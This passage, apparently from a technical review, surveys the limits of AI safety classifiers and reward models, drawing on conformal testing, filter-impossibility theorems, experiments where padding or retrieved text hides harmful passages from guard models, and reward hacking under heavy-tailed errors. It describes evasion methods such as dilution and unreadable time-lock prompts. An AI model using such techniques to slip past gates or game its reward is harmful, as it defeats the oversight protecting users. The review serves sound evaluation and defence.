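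Even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable, under mild conditions, for families with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways a family can divide a set of points. Neural networks with the usual activation functions generally have a finite VC dimension. For a finite set of inputs with one familiar class and no overlap, detection is learnable, again under mild conditions, exactly when the family contains every possible division into familiar and unfamiliar, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. With ten possible inputs there are 1,024 divisions, and the family needs at least 1,023 of them. A gate also has a finite number of possible inputs, but too many for any practical network to represent nearly every division of them.

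Another positive result covers cases where the familiar data can follow only a few possible distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector can come close to the best result both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed on images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both content and style, but that one algorithm shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. The difference is often less clear in text that reaches a gate, because a harmful request may closely resemble a harmless one.

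The negative theorems also assume that the method learns nothing about unfamiliar inputs in advance and must still cope with all those in the collection. A gate's developers can avoid this restriction by collecting past attacks or messages in other languages and training on them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, question the separate requirement that one rate ε(*n*) must hold for every case. If the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. However, a developer who doesn't know which case applies can't calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

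### Conformal p-values

A developer can guarantee a limit on false alarms without knowing anything about unfamiliar inputs. The method, known as conformal testing, works with any score. The developer sets aside *n* ordinary inputs that played no part in training and computes a strangeness score *s*ᵢ for each. A new input with score *s* then gets the p-value

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores *s*ᵢ ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1),

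and the detector rejects it if *p* ≤ α.

If the new input is also ordinary, all *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Without ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest. If it is the *k*-th highest, *k* − 1 calibration scores exceed it and *p* = *k*/(*n* + 1). The detector therefore rejects only when *k* ≤ α(*n* + 1), which has probability at most α. Ties can only make *p* larger, so *P*(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α for an ordinary input.

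With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the detector rejects a new input when nine or fewer calibration scores are at least as high as its own. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a detector set to reject at most 0.05% of ordinary inputs needs at least 1,999 calibration inputs to reject anything.

The guarantee covers only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't ensure that the detector catches bad ones. If the strangeness score were a random number, the guarantee would still hold, but the detector would reject only 1% of bad inputs, the same rate as for ordinary ones. The detector can do even worse on adversarial inputs, because an attacker may have made them look more typical than most ordinary messages. Also, *p* is not the probability that an input is ordinary, since calculating that would require knowing how common bad inputs are and what scores they get.

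Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in live use. If users start sending longer messages after the developer collects the calibration set, ordinary inputs may get higher strangeness scores, and the false-alarm rate can rise well above α. The guarantee is also only an average over inputs. If 2% of messages are in Portuguese, a detector could reject half of those and no others and still meet a 1% limit. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs, a continuous score and a 1% limit, the long-run false-alarm rate varies from set to set around 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

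### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A gate that runs on every message usually has to use much less compute than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models this difference in compute makes a reliable prompt filter impossible.

Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The filter's developers may query the model during training, but the filter does not have full access to the model's architecture and weights when in use. Innocent prompts come from a high-entropy source *G*, meaning one that produces a great many different prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers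 have proposed several constructions, whose security depends on unproven mathematical assumptions.

Under these assumptions, for every such source *G* there is an adversarial source *G*′, about as fast as *G*, whose prompts can make some model *M*′ produce harmful outputs. No filter significantly faster than *M*′ can distinguish these prompts from those of *G*. If such a filter accepts nearly all of the innocent prompts from *G*, it will also accept nearly all of the adversarial prompts from *G*′.

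The theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may behave in contrived ways, and they do not show that any model in use has the same weakness. They reply that contrived flaws in cryptography have later become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't indicate how likely the problem is in language models. A milder form of the same asymmetry arises without cryptography when the main model can process a language that the gate can't, which leaves the gate unable to evaluate messages in that language. Developers can fix that by training the gate on the language, whereas the theorem rules out every sufficiently fast filter.

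Ball and colleagues also show that even much more powerful filters fail if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key. Rewriting prompts instead of rejecting them, as in canonicalisation, can also fail. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive a given class of edits, some adversarial prompts can too.

Ball and colleagues also prove that for every model *M* there is another model *M*′ and a definition of harm such that the outputs of *M*′ are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from those of *M*. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem relies on a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can evaluate. Many gates have an easier task, such as recognising a threat or an insult, and Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

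Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model. Their theorems support the narrower claim that no method of building low-compute external filters works for every model. A particular filter may still work well for a particular model. The theorems also don't cover gates that read the guarded model's internal activations or pass suspicious cases to a slower judge. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the untrusted model unnecessary, and that someone would still have to align the filter. But a company might reasonably run two equally capable models if they tend to make different mistakes.

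### Selection against a reward model

A reward model's scores influence which answers it receives next, so its inputs can move steadily away from the data its developers used to train it. A common measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ_y *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)),

where *Q* is the original distribution of answers and *P* is the new one. It is 0 when the two are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

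The simplest form of selection is best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The derivation starts with all possible answers ranked by score from lowest to highest. Let *u*, between 0 and 1, be an answer's position in this ranking. If no single answer is likely, *u* is spread evenly for ordinary answers. The best of *n* falls below *u* only if all *n* answers do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*).

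For *n* = 16, the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* gives a divergence of about 1.84 nats. For *n* = 1,000 it gives only 5.91, because it grows with the logarithm of *n*. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers, and the true divergence is at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any *n*. The formula is nearly exact when repeated answers are improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for *n* = 16 and δ = one in a million.

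Best-of-*n* can make any particular answer at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model overrate it by ten points, while all other answers score about the same. Best-of-16 raises the share of flawed answers from 0.01% to about 0.16%.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. With a penalty for drifting from the original model π₀, training aims to maximise 𝔼[*r*] − β*D*(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

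π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

With β = 1, a ten-point error multiplies the weight of each flawed answer by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, so they make up about 69% of the output. With β = 5, they make up 0.07%.

The divergence measures how far the selected answers have moved from those of the model that wrote the candidates, not how wrong the reward model is about them. If developers collected the reward model's training data from an older language model, even the unselected answers may be unfamiliar to the reward model, so a small divergence is weak evidence that its scores are accurate.

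A penalty on this divergence may fail completely if the reward model's errors are sometimes enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the answer's true value and *X* is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

*e*^{tx} *P*(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0.

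They prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target *M* and any ε > 0 some policy (a way of choosing answers) has an average reward above *M* and a divergence below ε. If the true value is light-tailed, so that the heavy tail comes from the error, the average reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the original model's.

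The proof shifts a little probability onto extremely high rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above *x* is *x*⁻³, and a policy raises the probability of rewards above 10,000 to 0.001. This adds more than 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.02 nats to the divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 0.00001 also adds more than 10 points, but only 0.0003 nats. If the chance of exceeding *x* were *e*^{−x} instead, each of these changes would add about 10 nats. With light tails like this, the gain in average reward must be close to 0 when the divergence is close to 0.

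Real reward models may not meet the heavy-tail assumption. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 random token sequences, and also ran Starling on 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though Starling's result on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by about 13 nats and average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

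A grader with a maximum score, such as a test program that returns pass or fail, cannot produce the catastrophic case, though training can still exploit outputs that it wrongly passes. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under a fixed penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, the true value has no upper limit, and the distribution of rewards is continuous. Independence is the doubtful assumption, and they say that it seems not to hold in practice. They suggest this is why experiments find that heavy optimisation lowers true quality even with light-tailed rewards.

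One of their examples shows how selecting for high scores can fail when a reward model's errors depend on an answer's true quality. Suppose the model scores very good and very bad answers accurately but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its average error is 0 at every level of quality, and none of its errors are heavy-tailed. Yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to that of the original model.

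One response is to lower the score wherever the reward model is uncertain, but a single score carries no principled measure of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, replaces the score with a distribution of possible rewards and derives the cautious value

−β log 𝔼[exp(−*r*/β)].

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance *v*, this equals μ − *v*/(2β). Developers can approximate the distribution with several reward models. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 5 and two score it −5. The average is 3, but with β = 1 the cautious value is about −3.4. The method depends on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. If all ten share the same error and score the answer 5, the cautious value is also 5.

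## Experiments on safety classifiers

Proofs give little assurance about gates that take free text as input, so researchers test these gates by experiment. They change one property of an input, such as its length or the template around it, and count how often the gate's verdict is wrong. The most detailed results are about diluting harmful text with harmless text.

### Harmful passages in long neutral text

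In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of open guard models on short passages padded with neutral text. They took harmful and harmless passages from 17 public safety test sets. For the padding, they cut English Wikipedia articles into chunks and discarded every chunk that any of several guards flagged. They placed each passage at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between, in texts of 256 to 32,768 words. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the passage's label. Of the 30,400 inputs, 17,600 contain a harmful passage.

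Average recall of harmful passages fell from 76.0% in the shortest texts to 25.1% in the longest. Both averages cover 13 configurations and exclude the loose mode of two guards that Chen and colleagues ran in both strict and loose modes. Recall had already fallen to 64% at 1,024 words and 45% at 4,096. The share of harmless inputs that the guards passed changed by only about one percentage point on average. The table shows how much individual guards differed.

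| Guard | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Harmless inputs passed at 32,768 words | Unparseable verdicts at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 54.1% | 36.0% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
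| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 6.5% |

Scores on short text do not reliably predict performance on long text. At 256 words, WildGuard had slightly higher recall than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, but at 32,768 words it missed almost all the harmful passages, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught more than two thirds of them. ShieldGemma labelled all of the longest texts safe, so it scored perfectly on the harmless ones.

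Four models gave unparseable verdicts in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases at the longest length. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as wrong, whether the passage was harmful or harmless. A live service that fails closed would instead block these passages. If harmful passages produce unparseable verdicts as often as harmless ones, that would raise the average recall of 25.1% by about seven percentage points.

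Guards also detected passages at either end of a prompt more reliably than passages in the middle, and the difference grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384. The type of padding made less difference. In a smaller test of six guards, recall fell by 41 points with real chat conversations as padding, 35 points with code and 33 points with Chinese text.

### Dilution, length and context limits

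Padding lengthens a text and also dilutes it, making the harmful part a smaller share of the whole. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control that repeated the harmful passage until the text reached the target length. Recall on these 8,800 inputs fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 17.9 points, compared with 50.9 points for padded text. They conclude that dilution causes most of the failure and length a smaller part.

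The control could greatly understate the damage that context limits do to padded texts. If a text is too long for a model's context window and software cuts off the end, a padded text may lose its only harmful passage, while a repeated text still has many copies left.

The study's appendices list each guard's base model but not the size of its context window. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) gives a window of about 32,000 tokens for models from the families that WildGuard and PolyGuard are based on. A text of 32,768 English words usually has more tokens than that. The appendices describe a setting that extends the range for PolyGuard but mention none for WildGuard, so WildGuard may have received texts that it couldn't process properly.

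However, WildGuard's recall had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words, which is typically 5,000 to 6,000 tokens and far below the limit. Across the 13 configurations, about 31 points of the 51-point drop had occurred by that length. Unless some guards have very short windows, context limits can explain at most the other 20 points, and they may well explain some of those. When the harmful passage was at the very end of a prompt, recall fell from 55.5% at 16,384 words to 31.3% at 32,768, as expected if some guards lost the end of the text. Unparseable verdicts may also have contributed.

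The effect on a service depends on how many of its harmful inputs are long. Suppose 10% of them are like the longest texts in the test and the rest are like the shortest. The short inputs contribute 0.9 × 0.240 = 0.216 to the miss rate, and the long ones contribute 0.1 × 0.749 = 0.075, for a total of 0.291. The long inputs therefore cause about 26% of all misses, but overall recall falls only from 76.0% to 70.9%, which a developer could easily overlook. If 1% of harmful inputs are long, they cause about 3% of misses. An attacker who knows of the weakness can send only long inputs.

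### From attention to verdict

Dilution has a plausible cause in the way language models combine information. Each model has many attention heads. A head gives every token in the text a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a harmful passage has *m* tokens with score *a*, and the padding has *n* tokens with score *b*, the passage receives a total weight of

*m*·*e*^*a* / (*m*·*e*^*a* + *n*·*e*^*b*).

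Suppose the passage has 100 tokens that each score 3, and the padding tokens each score 0. With 300 padding tokens, the passage gets 87% of the weight. With 40,000, it gets less than 5%, although the ratio of a passage token's weight to a padding token's weight is the same.

Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six guards, at the last token of the input, where the guard computes its verdict. Averaged over all heads and layers, the weight on the harmful passage was 3.0 to 5.1 times smaller at 32,768 words than at 256. The margin, which is the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", also shrank. The guard answers "safe" when the margin drops below 0. In the control with repeated passages, the weight on the harmful text rose with length and the margin did not shrink systematically.

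Attention, margin and recall were also correlated when Chen and colleagues controlled for length. Over 48 combinations of guard and length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They acknowledge that some other factor could still drive all three, so they also intervened in the models directly.

The first intervention hid parts of the text from the model's attention. On texts of 8,192 words or more, recall was 47.8% with everything visible, 70.2% with only the harmful passage visible, and 24.0% with only an equal amount of random padding visible. Shortening the text therefore does not help unless the harmful part remains. The 24.0% is surprising because the guards were flagging neutral text, so some of the detections in the full texts may be false alarms that happened to fall on harmful inputs.

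The second intervention targeted the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the padding. Multiplying their attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. This is good evidence that these heads affect the verdict. But hiding the padding raised recall by 22.5 points, so strengthening these heads recovers only part of the loss. Most of them already attended more to the passage in the general-purpose models that developers trained into guards, and that training seems to have strengthened them.

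### Two remedies and their costs

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that require no retraining. Chunked detection splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece, and treats the whole text as unsafe if the guard flags any piece. Attention-head sharpening divides the scores of selected heads by a number τ below 1 before the softmax, which increases the differences between the scores. In the example above, τ = 0.5 raises the passage's score from 3 to 6 and its weight from under 5% to about 50%. Sharpening doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is, but it does require access to the model's internals.

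A lookup table selects the settings for each remedy based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a reply. The guard classifies the original text first, and an "unsafe" label is final. The table below gives averages for six guards on held-out padded texts. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *R* is recall and *P* is precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful.

| Measure | No remedy | Chunked detection | Attention-head sharpening |
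|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 64.9% | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| False-positive rate | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one ordinary run | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

Chunking raised the average score by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6 across five test sets, two of which contain only attack prompts. Weak guards gained the most: chunking added about 40 points for each of two NemotronGuard versions, but only 1.8 for Qwen3Guard and nothing for PolyGuard, which both performed better on long text to begin with.

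Chunking raises the false-positive rate because each piece gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm. If each of *N* pieces has an independent probability *q* of a false alarm, the probability of at least one in the whole text is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* = 0.1% and 512 pieces, this probability is 40%. Without the lookup table, the measured false-positive rate at 32,768 words was 75.5% for pieces of 64 words and 34.9% for pieces of 512. Ordinary documents could produce more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues had removed every chunk of Wikipedia text that their screening guards flagged.

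F1 understates the effect that chunking's extra wrong flags would have in a live service, because 58% of the inputs in the padded set are harmful. At the rates in the table, chunking would add about 1,250 wrong flags per 10,000 harmless inputs. The rates are probably lower for everyday messages, because the harmless passages come from safety test sets, some of which contain deliberately alarming wording. The increase could still be too large for a service that blocks every flagged text. Such a service might instead send texts flagged only by the chunked pass to a slower judge.

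The test also suits chunking unusually well, because each harmful passage is short and complete in itself. Chunking may miss harm that emerges only when a reader combines sentences from different pages. It may also separate part of a reply from the prompt that gives it meaning, whereas exchange classifiers are designed to keep that prompt. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on another guard model, describes a long-text test that includes harmful content spread over several places, but the test has only 282 items.

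### Lists of sentences and retrieved documents

Results for general-purpose language models suggest that dilution is not peculiar to the training of guard models, which uses mostly short texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked the models to identify the hateful, offensive or toxic ones by number. The lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, with some of up to 30,000 tokens for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The researchers drew 128 random lists for each setting.

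Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. Raising the share of harmful text from 5% to 50% at a fixed length improved both. The second experiment complements the control used by Chen and colleagues because it changes that share without changing the length or repeating a passage.

The models often returned roughly the right number of sentences but picked the wrong ones. When they judged sentences one at a time, they tended to flag too many. On toxic comments, for instance, Llama 3 caught 98.4% of the harmful sentences, but only 28.4% of the sentences it flagged were harmful. Judging single sentences is an extreme form of chunking, and like other chunking it increases both recall and false alarms.

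Harmful sentences were generally easiest to find in the first third of a list and hardest in the last third, but in the guard tests, detection was better at both ends of a prompt. The tasks and lengths differ, so neither result gives a general rule about which part of a text a gate is likely to overlook. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that all three models detected explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse. They caution that the task may be easier than moderating a real discussion because random sentences don't form a coherent text.

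A small amount of neutral text, such as a document retrieved to help with an answer, can change a safety classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia extracts. The extracts changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. When the classifiers judged replies instead of requests, the extracts changed 8.4% of verdicts.

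A single extract produced most of this effect, and using ten changed few more verdicts. This seems to conflict with the steady decline in the padded texts. The difference may be because each extract has at least 1,000 characters, so the first one already makes a one-sentence request a small share of the input.

On 1,569 harmless requests with alarming wording, the extracts corrected more false alarms than they caused. Neutral text apparently moves verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the request is harmful. A team that monitors only false positives could therefore think that adding retrieved documents had improved its guard, even though the guard was missing more harmful requests.

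She and her colleagues tried two simple fixes. When told to ignore retrieved documents, three of the five guards changed fewer verdicts on requests, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong. Asking one model to reason for longer reduced changes on requests by about half a point. With the same fix, a smaller model used up its token allowance while reasoning and gave no verdict in around 20% of cases.

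### Templates and newly written prompts

The template that surrounds a message may also differ from the one a guard's developers used in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran five guards on 1,445 prompts with each of seven templates, most of them written for other guards. Accuracy, the share of all prompts a guard classifies correctly, varied across templates by 1.0 percentage point for Qwen3Guard-8B, 1.2 for Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, 3.3 for LlamaGuard-3-1B and 6.8 for Nemotron-Safety-8B. For ShieldGemma-2B it varied by 20.7 points, from 48.6% to 69.3%.

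A wrong template can therefore do almost no harm to one guard but severe harm to another, so developers need to test each guard separately. The correct template isn't always the best one either. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored highest with the template written for ShieldGemma. Differences of about a point may be due to chance, because Young ran each prompt only once per template, with some randomness in the output. Nemotron-Safety-8B also gave unparseable answers in 13% to 21% of cases, so part of its drop in score may come from the format of its answers rather than from misjudging the prompts.

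Young also compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error for the new prompts is about eight points, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Accuracy can mislead here because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will score much better on the public set even if it recognises new attacks just as well as old ones. This appears to have happened with LlamaGuard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8% even though Young's overall figures imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to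 36% of the harmful new ones, so it was worse at recognising the new attacks.

The mix of prompts also weakens Young's recommendation to judge guards mainly by how well they generalise. The two guards with the smallest drops, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, classified only about 65% of harmless prompts correctly, and flagging too many prompts improves a guard's score on a set in which nearly every prompt is harmful.

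One explanation for Qwen3Guard-8B's drop in performance is benchmark contamination, meaning that test prompts or close copies of them were in the model's training data. The guard may then recognise familiar wording but fail to detect the same kind of harm in new wording. Young considers this possible but says the results can't prove it.

The new prompts may be harder than the public ones. Many present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, whereas the public prompts are often blunt, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some labels are also debatable. One published example of a prompt labelled malicious asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many companies would want to know. Young reports close agreement between annotators, but a guard with a different policy could reasonably allow the question.

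A better test of contamination would reword the public prompts while keeping their meaning and bluntness. If accuracy fell sharply, memorised wording would be the likely cause. If accuracy held up, the new prompts probably differ from the public ones in difficulty or labelling. Stability across templates can't replace this test. Young suggests that stability may indicate how well a guard generalises, but Qwen3Guard-8B was the most stable of the five guards and had the largest drop on new prompts.

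Contamination could also affect the results on long texts. Chen and colleagues took their passages from public test sets, including some published by the developers of WildGuard and NemotronGuard, so the 76.0% recall on short texts may be too high for unseen material. Contamination is a less convincing explanation for the fall in recall as texts get longer, because the passages at every length come from the same collection.

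Attackers can craft harmful requests that guards miss. The six guards that Chen and colleagues studied most closely caught an average of 73.6% of the prompts in one set of long attacks and 65.0% in another. Attackers can also cause false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made guards for images and text reject harmless requests.

### From test sets to live traffic

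*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied prompts that were long to begin with, rather than harmful paragraphs placed in encyclopaedia articles. The guard it tested compares a language model's internal activations on a new prompt with its activations on 100 labelled examples. Ronchetti measured the guard's performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000.

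Dilution by neutral text is unlikely to be the main cause of the guard's difficulty with long prompts, because the harmful content ran through the whole prompt. A separate text-comparison method worked about equally well on the first, middle and last sections. The guard's labelled examples were all short, and adding a set of long examples for use on long prompts raised AUROC to 0.722. Much of the difficulty therefore came from unfamiliar length, which developers can address by adding labelled examples of similar length.

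Truncating the prompts also reduced performance only slightly. A component that read only the first 256 tokens still reached AUROCs of 0.811 and 0.758 with two models. The same truncation would remove most of the harmful passages in the padded texts of Chen and colleagues, so a developer who relied on only one of these tests could choose the wrong remedy. Truncation may be adequate for a forum where abusive posts are abusive throughout, but not for an assistant that reads contracts and web pages.

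None of these experiments measured how many harmful inputs in a real service are long, where the harmful part usually lies, or how often retrieved documents reach the guard. The 10% in the calculation above is an assumption. The experiments also tested guards in isolation, but a missed request causes harm only if the main model complies and no later gate stops the reply. Commercial services may already split long texts or use stronger classifiers, and there is less public evidence about them. Young, for example, excluded these services because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

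A company could measure recall on its own traffic, but harmful inputs are usually rare. If one long input in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to label about a million to find 100 harmful ones, and an estimated recall near 50% would still have a margin of error of about ten points. Inserting known harmful passages into copies of real, harmless documents would take much less work and would test the guard on the lengths, languages and formats that the service receives. The company would still have to guess how closely the inserted passages resemble what its users send.

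## Experiments on reward models and automated graders

Researchers test a safety classifier by comparing its outputs with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". A reward model's scores are harder to check, because nobody can say whether an answer deserves 3.2 points. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so developers often train and test reward models on such comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

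The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each competitor a positive strength, and the probability that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. A reward model sets the strength of an answer with score *r* at exp(*r*). For two answers to the same prompt, with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂,

*P*(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂).

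Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 therefore predict that people will choose the first answer about 80% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), where *r*_w is the score of the answer people chose and *r*_l the score of the one they rejected. If people chose the first answer, this loss is 0.22. If they chose the second, it is 1.62, and the update lowers the first answer's score relative to the second's.

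Only the difference between scores for the same prompt affects the loss. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score has no fixed meaning across prompts. The model can also lower its loss by rewarding any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. If people chose the longer answer in most training pairs, that feature can be length, even if they chose those answers for other reasons.

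Researchers look for such shortcuts by changing an input without changing its quality and checking whether the ranking flips, or by optimising answers against the reward model and checking whether true quality rises with the score.

### Rewording the input

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) modifies pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Its 28 transformations should not change which answer is better. Some use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. The paper tests ten leading reward models, of which seven output a score and three are language models prompted to pick the better answer.

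Accuracy fell substantially across models of every type and size, often to below the 50% expected from random guessing. The clearest example is in mathematics, where RewardBench always puts the correct solution's final answer in a box and the wrong solution's under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, so the original score had depended partly on the format.

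Some of the other transformations are less clear-cut. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. The programs work as before, but a reviewer could reasonably mark them down for the misleading comments.

The transformations also changed which models ranked highest. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a developer who picks a reward model from a public ranking may not get the most reliable one. Other researchers have since adopted the test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, used it to compare three training methods on Gemma and Qwen models.

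Most of the transformations change both answers in the same way, so they can miss biases that affect both scores equally. Suppose a reward model adds two points to any answer written in bullet points. Converting both answers to bullet points raises both scores by two, so the ranking stays the same. In training, however, answers with bullet points are compared with answers without them, and the extra two points lead the trained model to use bullet points more often. Swapping the formats in the mathematics pairs avoids this problem because it changes the two answers differently.

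### Training paraphrases to equal scores

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For an answer *y* with a target score *s* and a paraphrase *y*′, the loss is

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′))²,

with α = 10 in most of their experiments. The second term is 0 for a model that gives every answer the same score, so a large α can make a model more stable but worse at telling good answers from bad ones. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way. "Chat Hard" contains conversations in which the difference between the answers is subtle.

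| Subset | Standard: original inputs | Standard: transformed inputs | Loss (points) | Paraphrase-trained: original inputs | Paraphrase-trained: transformed inputs | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

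The remedy roughly halved the accuracy lost when Chat Hard inputs were transformed, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original inputs, which fell by 4.2 points. Accuracy on the transformed inputs rose by only 3.6 points. On the safety subset, the remedy lowered accuracy on both kinds of input.

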